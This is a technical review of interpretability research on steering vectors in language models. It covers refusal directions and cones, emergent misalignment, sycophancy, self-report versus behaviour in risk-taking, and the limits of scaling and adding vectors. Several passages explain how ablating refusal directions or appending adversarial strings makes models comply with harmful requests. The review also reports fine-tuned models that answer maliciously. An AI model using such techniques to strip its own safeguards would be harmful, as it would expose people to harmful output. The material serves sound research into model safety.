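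Li and colleagues also object that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not the acquisition of an evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. But this pattern is compatible with a single direction. A LoRA correction of the form (a·x)b always lies along b, while its size depends on a·x. If a·x is largest for inputs that resemble the training data, the model will misbehave more on those inputs even though the direction stays the same. The low cosines between datasets are a more serious problem for a universal direction.

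A direction may be sufficient to produce a behaviour only at certain steering strengths and layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering Qwen3.5-27B caused the most misalignment at a moderate strength. Stronger steering made the text degenerate, and steering at higher layers had almost no effect.

### Behaviours that steering does not reliably change

The results so far are mostly averages over many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts in 40 datasets, most of them about a model's stated personality or opinions, using the chat models Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. Each prompt was a question with two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. As they increased the steering strength,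 they recorded the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other. They call the slope of this difference against steering strength "steerability". It is positive if steering works and negative if steering has the opposite effect.

In every dataset the slope varied widely between questions, and in several it was negative for almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. For example, if the slope is +2 for 55% of questions and −1 for the rest, the average is +0.65, which looks like a modest success.

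The multiple-choice format partly explains why steering works on some questions and backfires on others. A vector that only pushed the model towards the letter A would help when A was the target answer and backfire when B was. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues randomised the letters when they built the vectors, but steerability still depended on which letter, or which of "yes" and "no", stood for the target. These factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

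Many behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the models may not represent these behaviours linearly, or that the models may have several representations for what people regard as one behaviour. Braun, who studied the same kind of unreliability, favours the view that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

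Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the instructions around those prompts. Steerability was also similar across the two models, so it seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences between models. The study tested up to 36 models from 14 families, but it did not use differences in means or examine behaviours like refusal. One method used function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The study compared the model's accuracy using this method with its accuracy when it saw five examples.

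With the default settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. An extensive search over settings raised this to 52%. A related method, which replaces the whole activation with one recorded from a prompt with examples, reached 35%. A third method, DoLa, doesn't use a steering vector. It was meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at different layers, but its clear gains on the original Llama models mostly did not appear in newer ones. The study is a good reason to distrust a steering result from one or two models, although it doesn't directly test whether behaviours correspond to directions.

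Steering also has to be compared with simply asking the model for the behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method could make two Gemma-2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. It used 500 concepts for each of the four layers tested. A judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. Its score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

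| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was far better than difference in means for steering, but much of the gap comes from how the direction is found, not from the concepts lacking directions. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which also adds a single vector for each concept but learns it by gradient descent, training it jointly for detection and steering. ReFT-r1 more than doubled the score of difference in means. At one layer of the smaller model it reached 0.633, close to prompting at 0.698.

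The table also shows that how well a direction detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. A linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but was less than half as good for steering. When Wu and colleagues selected sparse autoencoder directions by how well they detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

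The concepts came from automatic labels for the directions in sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues note that these labels tend to describe particular words or tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Steering may do better on character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user, than on concepts such as a bridge. *PERSONA* (2026) used vectors built automatically from trait descriptions to control the personality of LLaMA-3-8B. Steering with these vectors scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark, compared with 8.39 for a simple prompt. When a much smaller model wrote the instructions for building the vectors, the score was still 8.93.

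### Is it the model's own variable?

Adding or ablating a vector puts a model into a state it might never reach by itself. To show that a direction is a variable the model normally uses, one also needs evidence from its normal operation. If the direction carries the information that determines a behaviour, then edits to the input text that change the behaviour should also change the activations' component along that direction.

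Certain strings of characters, when added to a harmful request, cause a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. Arditi and colleagues took one such string that worked on Qwen 1.8B and compared the model's activations with and without it. With the string present, the refusal direction was about as weak as it is on harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left it strong. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also attended to the added string instead of the request.

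This also suggests what the direction represents. If it represented only harm, it should have stayed strong, because the request was still harmful. Zou and colleagues had found a direction for harmfulness in another model, Vicuna 13B, that such strings hardly affected. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found therefore seems closer to the decision to refuse, at least in Qwen 1.8B. They tested the effect of only one string, on this one model.

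The evidence for emergent misalignment is less consistent. Li and colleagues took eight questions and either added a few random tokens to the end of each or rephrased them. Adding tokens left the meaning almost unchanged, but a model's average malice on the same question could vary by more than 50 points out of 100. If the misalignment direction determined this behaviour, the component along it should have risen and fallen with the malice. In one model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 for added tokens but only 0.15 for rephrased questions. In another model, it was −0.06 for added tokens. A direction that Li and colleagues had fitted specifically to predict malice had a higher correlation in every case, ranging from 0.33 to 0.75.

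Researchers can also trace a direction back to the components that write to it. Haseeb and Tahir did this in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, trained respectively on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. If the rankings were random, even one shared head would be very unlikely. However, all three models started from the same original model, and the example answers used to define all three directions came from the medical model.

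Haseeb and Tahir then restored the top five heads in each misaligned model to their original outputs. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Restoring randomly chosen heads from the same layers gave average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but in all three models the rate was clearly lower after restoring the top five heads than after restoring random ones.

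So the direction helped identify components that contribute to the behaviour, but this doesn't show that those components act through the direction. Restoring a head changes its whole output, most of which may lie along other directions. A stricter test would restore only the part of each head's output along the misalignment direction and check whether the behaviour still changed as much.

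## Is a behaviour one direction or several?

In many chat models, one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off. Researchers have also found evidence that other directions can do this, and that "refusal" covers several behaviours. However, different directions can act through the same mechanism.

### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from a difference in means. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) instead searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. It optimised a vector so that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it stops refusals without changing responses to harmless requests. The last requirement reduced side effects. Ablating the difference in means lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimised direction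 lowered it only to 67.9. The difference in means therefore probably includes components unrelated to refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and form every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The result is a cone. A subspace also allows negative λs. In two dimensions, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, while their subspace is the whole plane. The restriction is necessary because if adding b makes a model refuse more, adding −b should make it refuse less, so a subspace can't consist entirely of directions that increase refusal.

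Wollschläger and colleagues optimised each cone's basis vectors together with random combinations of them, then tested 256 random directions from the cone. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions in a cone got much worse as its dimension grew, though less so in larger models.

A five-dimensional cone does not imply that refusal has five parts. The earlier toy model refuses whenever its coordinates sum to more than 3. If it has four dimensions and a harmful request produces (1, 1, 1, 1), ablating any one axis lowers the sum from 4 to 3, so the model answers. Ablating any other direction in the cone of the four axes lowers the sum even more. If the same total were spread over five coordinates of 0.8, ablating one axis would leave 3.2 and the model would still refuse. The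 sum alone can therefore produce a cone, limit its dimension, and make ablation fail for the basis vectors before it fails for the directions between them. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that ablation does tend to fail for the basis vectors first.

In Gemma 2 2B, different directions from a four-dimensional cone tended to work on different prompts. This may be another reason to think that the directions differ, but the toy model would show the same pattern if requests differed in which coordinates were large.

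### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Ablating one direction doesn't change the component along a perpendicular direction at the same layer, but it can change that component at later layers. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, which gives (2, 3). If we ablate the direction (1, 0) before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged. The ablation doesn't immediately change the component along (0, 1), but makes it 1 instead of 3 after the next layer.

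Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised a refusal direction that was exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. So they proposed a stricter criterion. Two directions v and w are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, v) = cos(h without w, v)

and the same holds with v and w swapped. Here "h without w" is the activation when w has been ablated at that layer and all earlier ones.

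They added a penalty for violating this criterion and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, but directions found later had less effect. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, whereas combining differences in means from several layers brought no improvement. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

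That conclusion goes further than the criterion allows. Two directions can have no effect on each other and still feed into the same decision. In the model that refuses according to a sum, the coordinates could remain separate until the last step, and ablating two of them would lower the sum more than ablating one. The experiments are good evidence of separate routes to refusal, but those routes may lead to a single decision. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

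### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information, requests for things the model can't do, and questions that treat the model as a person. Another category is harmless requests that models refuse because the requests sound dangerous. Each category's direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on that category's prompts and on benign prompts.

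In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between directions for different categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosine similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is weak evidence that the two kinds of refusal have anything in common, even though it would be far above chance for random directions. Ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting an average taken over the same pool of benign prompts. If the benign average and the averages for two refusal categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60° apart and their cosine is exactly 0.5. Three unrelated sets of prompts could easily produce this. Values far from 0.5 are more informative, such as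 0.92 between hate speech and crime, or 0.13 between general safety and incomplete requests.

Despite these differences, steering along the directions had similar effects. The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. Results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were mostly similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

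However, directions have little room to differ when a model refuses almost everything. At a moderate strength of 60, the share of benign prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 47% for the incomplete-request direction to 100% for the hate-speech direction. A better argument for a shared mechanism is that different directions reach similar trade-offs at different strengths. At strength 30, the hate-speech direction led to refusals of 98% of harmful prompts and 65% of benign ones. The direction for treating the model as a person produced almost the same rates, 100% and 66%, at strength 60. Both may change the same underlying quantity, with the hate-speech direction needing about half the strength.

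Steering along the directions also changed the reasons given for refusing. Gemma's refusals all mentioned its limitations as an AI when it was steered along the treating-as-a-person direction, and all mentioned harm or ethics when it was steered along the direction for unqualified professional advice. The pattern was less clear in the other two models. To separate the reason for refusing from the topic, the researchers rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities but kept their topics. Steering along the direction built from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that mentioned a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting they tried did not have this effect.

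Ablation distinguished the categories better. Removing one safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in most safety categories, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of prompts in most non-safety categories. So the safety direction can make a model refuse almost anything, but only some kinds of refusal depend on it.

### A common core with specific parts

These results can fit together if the directions share a common part. When n unit vectors all have cosine c with each other, the cosine between each one and their average is

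√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For 11 unit vectors with a pairwise cosine similarity of c = 0.5, each vector's cosine similarity with the average direction is 0.74. A push along any of them moves the activation 74% as far along the average direction as an equal push along the average itself. If the decision to refuse depends on the average direction, and the wording of the refusal depends on the rest of each vector, then a strong enough push along any of them will produce refusals, but the wording will differ. Ablating one direction may leave enough of the others for the model to refuse.

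*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern using sparse autoencoders. For each category, the researchers ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. In one layer of Gemma, 893 features were among the top 1,000 for all 11 categories, while others appeared in only a few lists. Some of this overlap probably also comes from using the same benign prompts for every category, so the shared features may partly represent being unlike an ordinary request.

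Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own controls. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about a fictional entity, and another asks for something it should refuse on safety grounds. The other two are versions of these that the model can answer. In six models, the highest cosine similarity between the knowledge and safety directions at any layer ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Because the controls are separate, this is much better evidence of a common component.

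Son and colleagues then split each unit direction into a common part, the average of the two, and a specific remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. Both lengths follow from the cosine c, as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), so they add no new evidence, but they do show that two directions with a high cosine can still differ noticeably.

The overlap was also uneven. A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on the safety prompts. The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly in the upper layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies why, although probes alone can't show that the model uses the information in this order.

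### When one word covers several behaviours

"Sycophancy" can mean agreeing with a user who is wrong or flattering the user. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared both with genuine agreement, meaning agreement with a user who is right. For example, a model is being sycophantic if it knows that 18 − 12 is 6 but agrees with a user who says it is 5. Their main experiments therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

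In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

Even a cosine near zero is compatible with a common part. Suppose that agreeing adds a vector u to the activation, and that the user's claim being true adds a perpendicular vector t. The direction for genuine agreement is then proportional to u + t, and the one for sycophantic agreement to u − t. The cosine between them is

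(|u|² − |t|²) / (|u|² + |t|²)

which is 1 if t is zero and 0 if u and t are equally long. So the early layers could represent only agreement and the later ones agreement and truth, with the same agreement vector u throughout.

Steering is a better test of whether the behaviours are separate. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. But Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, and the unsteered model already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. A single direction for agreement would therefore have given the same result, since steering it up could raise only sycophantic agreement and steering it down could lower only genuine agreement.

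Vennemeyer and colleagues' test on harder questions from TruthfulQA is more convincing. Without steering, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with misinformation from the user and 6.2% agreed with a true claim, so both rates could rise. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. This suggests that the two kinds of agreement are partly separable. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger on the artificial questions, but they had no natural benchmark for praise.

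Earlier researchers could still steer "sycophancy" with one vector, because a difference in means computed from mixed examples combines the directions those examples involve. Even if two directions are perpendicular, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

A similar problem arises with models' self-reports. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured their risk-taking with two questionnaires and two games in which pursuing a larger reward increases the risk of losing it. In one game the player chooses how many cards to turn over, and in the other how many times to pump a balloon that may burst. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of steering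 along random directions.

Directions built from descriptions of personality traits passed this test in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of 40 for the games. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had only weak effects on the questionnaires. One of the trait methods was based on persona vectors, so a persona vector may make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it take more risks.

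Directions built from instructions for a particular game seemed to change both, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as the instruction to flip as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed these and other superficial cues from the directions, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained, compared with 74% for directions built from the model's own choices.

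The directions for self-report and behaviour were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers added a self-report direction and a behaviour direction with matching signs, both measures moved the same way in 91% of cases. When they reversed one sign, the measures moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so the model's self-reports could become more cautious while its behaviour became riskier.

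Risk-taking appears to need several directions for actions alone, separate from any direction for words. The own-choice directions kept only 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues tested them on the other game. They may represent something like "turn over more cards" rather than a general willingness to take risks.

### Values that need two dimensions

In all these examples, a behaviour can be more or less present, so a position on a line can describe it. This doesn't work as well for days of the week, because a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days farthest apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. On a circle, every day can be next to the days before and after it.

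In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To distinguish a circle from a pair of ordinary features, they call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The coordinates of a circle can't be independent, because x² + y² is fixed, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y. Real activations meet the definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came to it.

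They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B completed prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and got 31 and 29 of 49 right. On the same task with months, the models got 125 and 143 of 144 right. The researchers then replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also had circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can have the representation without being able to calculate with it.

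The circle also shows why adding a constant vector can fail. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), whose angle is closest to Thursday's. The same vector therefore moves Monday forward a day and Friday back a day. Moving every day forward requires a rotation, which adding a single steering vector can't produce.

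These features are still linear in the sense that each lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether more exist. For behaviours, the circle mainly suggests that one direction may not be enough to represent a choice between several alternatives. Refusing more often may need only one direction, but refusing for one reason rather than another could need several.

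### How much does the first direction capture?

One way to count the directions behind a behaviour is to add directions until more of them stop improving control over it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably control it. Steering and ablation should both improve as dimensions are added up to that number, then level off. An intervention succeeds only if the response changes as intended and remains coherent.

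In tests of subspaces with one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was nearly as effective as several for refusals of harmful requests. Different methods of finding that direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. This agrees with the work on cones, since a behaviour can need only one direction even when many directions would work.

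Refusal in general was harder to control. Wang and colleagues compared refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions, and tested prompts that included an instruction to refuse everything. Even five dimensions did not control refusal reliably. But ablating three or five dimensions made some of Qwen's responses incoherent, which lowers the score even if the subspace captures refusal well.

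A single direction that works proves that one dimension is enough for that test, but if five directions fail, the behaviour does not necessarily need six, because the method may have chosen the wrong five. For instance, two of the methods pick the directions in which the differences between refusing and helpful examples are largest or vary most, but later layers may not use those directions.

Using extra dimensions can also do harm. Steering a model towards some other behaviour can weaken its refusals, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tests whether removing the part of the steering vector that affects refusal fixes this. In most settings, removing one dimension made the steered model at least as resistant to harmful requests as the unsteered one. Removing four or eight brought no meaningful further gain in safety and weakened the intended behaviour more,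 because the additional dimensions overlapped with that behaviour.

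## Does a direction keep its effect when it is scaled or combined?

If a behaviour is linear in the activations, a longer steering vector should produce more of the same effect, and the sum of two vectors should produce both effects. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that neither property is reliable. Hewitt calls them "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition", terms from a 2024 post by Chris Olah of Anthropic.

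Let s(h) be the strength of a behaviour when the activation is h, for example the log odds of refusing. (A probability wouldn't do, because it can't keep growing in proportion to anything once it is near 1.) If v alone changes s by a, and w alone changes it by b, the two properties are

s(h + αv) = s(h) + αa

s(h + v + w) = s(h) + a + b

Any smooth function is approximately linear over small enough changes, so the effects of small vectors will scale and add in almost any model. The claim is therefore informative only for vectors long enough to change behaviour, and these can be large. Jalal-Kamali's clarification vector, for instance, was about as long as a typical activation.

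### One vector with four effects

Hewitt trained steering vectors for common language models by gradient descent on a "KL-regularized likelihood". The likelihood term favours vectors that make the desired responses more probable. The other term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Such penalties are usually meant to keep steering from changing a model's predictions more than necessary.

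In the first experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction v and four steering strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v made the model perform only the first task, adding α₂v made it perform only the second, and so on. One task was to write with negative sentiment on prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a language model judged the responses. The four lengths produced four different behaviours, whereas they should have produced four degrees of one behaviour if length measured intensity.

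The second experiment tested addition. Hewitt learned a vector v₁ that steers the model toward one task and a vector v₂ that steers it toward another, such that v₁ + v₂ steers it toward a third, unrelated task.

Both experiments optimised vectors specifically for these properties. The results therefore show that such vectors exist, but not how often vectors found by other methods behave this way.

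### Are these vectors natural?

Hewitt sees no reason to consider differences in means, or the directions in a sparse autoencoder, more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. An average of activations in a space of thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. One could object that the hypothesis is only about natural vectors, and that gradient descent can find strange ones that the model would never produce itself. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks this distinction matters to define it, and accepts that a good definition may exist.

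Such a definition would have to exclude Hewitt's vectors without mentioning scaling or addition, because otherwise the hypothesis would be true by definition. It would also have to include the vectors that researchers use, and give some reason to expect those to scale and add properly.

A direction could be called natural if it matches a sparse autoencoder feature, but that standard seems to exclude too much. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, made steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using four methods at five layers, and broke each vector down into autoencoder features. The features for the intended concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Either the vectors or the autoencoder's features could be responsible for the mismatch, but they can't both be the standard of naturalness.

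Another candidate criterion, that steering should keep activations close to those that occur on ordinary text, wouldn't pick out a set of natural directions. It is a condition on the steered activation h + αv, so whether a vector counts as natural would depend on its length and on the activation h we add it to.

### Ordinary vectors at different lengths

Differences in means do not have a constant effect either. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed them in a simplified model where the activation feeds straight into the output and training has fitted the data perfectly. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average log probability after texts that don't. Steering with strength α then makes the probability of z proportional to

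p(z) · exp(αM(z))

where p(z) is its probability without steering. The probability of z grows with α as long as M(z) is above the average of M over the model's current predictions. But steering shifts the predictions towards tokens with high M, so that average keeps rising, and it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M.

Suppose we steer towards sadness and the possible next words are "fine", "sad" and "despairing", with M equal to −1, 0 and 1 and starting probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%. At α = 2 the probabilities are about 18%, 54% and 28%. At α = 4 they are about 1%, 20% and 79%. "Sad" is less likely at α = 4 than without steering, even though the combined probability of "sad" and "despairing" rises from 30% without steering to 82% at α = 2 and 99% at α = 4.

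Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in eleven language models that, as a direction was scaled up, the probabilities of individual words rose and fell, while the share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated.

The same arithmetic could explain Hewitt's results. Suppose each task has a score that is a linear function of the activation, and the model performs the task with the highest score. As a vector gets longer, tasks whose scores rise faster overtake tasks that started higher, so one direction can select several tasks in turn. Adding two vectors can fail for the same reason, by selecting a task that neither vector selects alone. For example, suppose three tasks start with equal scores, v₁ raises them by 4, 0 and 3, and v₂ raises them by 0, 4 and 3. Then v₁ selects task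 1 and v₂ selects task 2, but their sum raises the scores by 4, 4 and 6 and selects task 3.

Hewitt describes the experiments as showing "highly non-linear processing of activation directions". That may be true, but task scores that change linearly with the vector's length could also explain the results. With linear scores, each task can have the highest score over only one unbroken range of lengths, so a task that disappeared and came back as the vector grew would rule out the linear explanation.

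On either explanation, the experiments refute the idea that every direction that steers effectively has a single meaning. A researcher who finds that αv makes a model write negatively can't conclude that v represents negativity, or that 2αv will make the model more negative. The experiments don't refute the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, and Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the rate of clarifying questions rose steadily as α increased from −12 to +12. When Kocielnik and colleagues added together a self-report direction and a behaviour direction for risk-taking, both measures usually moved as intended. Hewitt objects to relying on such linearity in safety work without testing it each time.

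Adding vectors for several traits is known to be difficult. *Steering language models in multiple directions* introduces one alternative, K-steering, which trains a classifier to recognise several tones of voice and then uses the classifier's outputs to change the activations. In preliminary tests, K-steering did better than adding difference-in-means vectors.

### Very long vectors

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when α is extremely large, the output depends only on v and not on the prompt. Every layer of a transformer normalises its input to a standard size, which limits how much each later layer can add to the residual stream, so αv eventually outweighs everything else in the sum. They also found that at α = 200, a vector for "evil" made words like "horrifying", "destruction" and "terror" more likely as the next token.

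A model steered too strongly produces words related to the concept but doesn't behave in the intended way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20. Judges' scores for the target trait rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting and style, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

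Too much steering can go unnoticed when researchers measure only the target behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a model towards obeying its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, over conflicting instructions from the user. In one example, the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense. At a steering coefficient of +5, the response passed the automatic tense check, but its meaning was distorted.

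### Regions where little changes

A vector can also be too short to do anything. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in". They recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. Then they ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by

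A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value.

The distance stayed nearly flat, jumped sharply and was then nearly flat again, whereas it would have grown in proportion to α if the rest of the network were linear. Janiak and colleagues infer that the space contains stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and that the path had crossed from one into another. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the distance grew almost linearly, which they take to mean that both activations were in the same region.

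When the test was repeated with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and became sharper during training. In untrained networks the curves were close to straight, so models learn these regions. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

If steering crosses such boundaries, doubling a short vector may change nothing, while a small further increase changes the behaviour completely. Two vectors can also have an effect together that neither has alone. In the earlier toy model, which refuses when its coordinates sum to more than 3, adding 2 to either coordinate of (0, 0) does nothing, but adding 2 to both causes a refusal. However, the evidence for these boundaries comes from moving between two real activations near the start of the network. Steering usually takes place in the middle layers and may move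 activations to places where no real ones lie.

### Curved paths and rotations

Adding a vector moves every activation in a straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire's summary of its own research, argues that this works when the concept itself lies on a straight line. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. A straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle, and its midpoint is only 22% of the radius from the centre, so the midpoint is not much closer to any one day than to the others.

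*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. A smooth curve through these averages is a manifold, a curved line or surface inside a larger space. The researchers then replaced the model's activation with points along this curve, or along a straight line between the same two ends. Along the curve, the predictions moved through the days in order, but along the straight line they jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes the most likely word wasn't a day.

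To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered predictions and measured how far the steered predictions strayed from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when they are identical. Averaged over the path, it was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line for weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 for people's ages. Over all four tasks, which also included months and letters, straight steering strayed 2.8 times as far on average.

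Passing through typical activations gives typical predictions, which is not very surprising, so the reverse test is more informative. The researchers chose a path through typical predictions and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted activation curve as a target. The resulting paths resembled that curve more than they resembled a straight line, although the match was much weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

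Both methods start and end at the same activations, so following the curve only has an advantage at the points in between. That matters for someone who wants a model to be moderately cautious, but less for someone who only wants to switch refusal off. All four language tasks also had a known order, which behaviours like refusal lack. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly used distributions of numbers. When it steered in a straight line to change the mean, the predictions left the family of distributions with the intended spread, and following the curve kept them closer to it.

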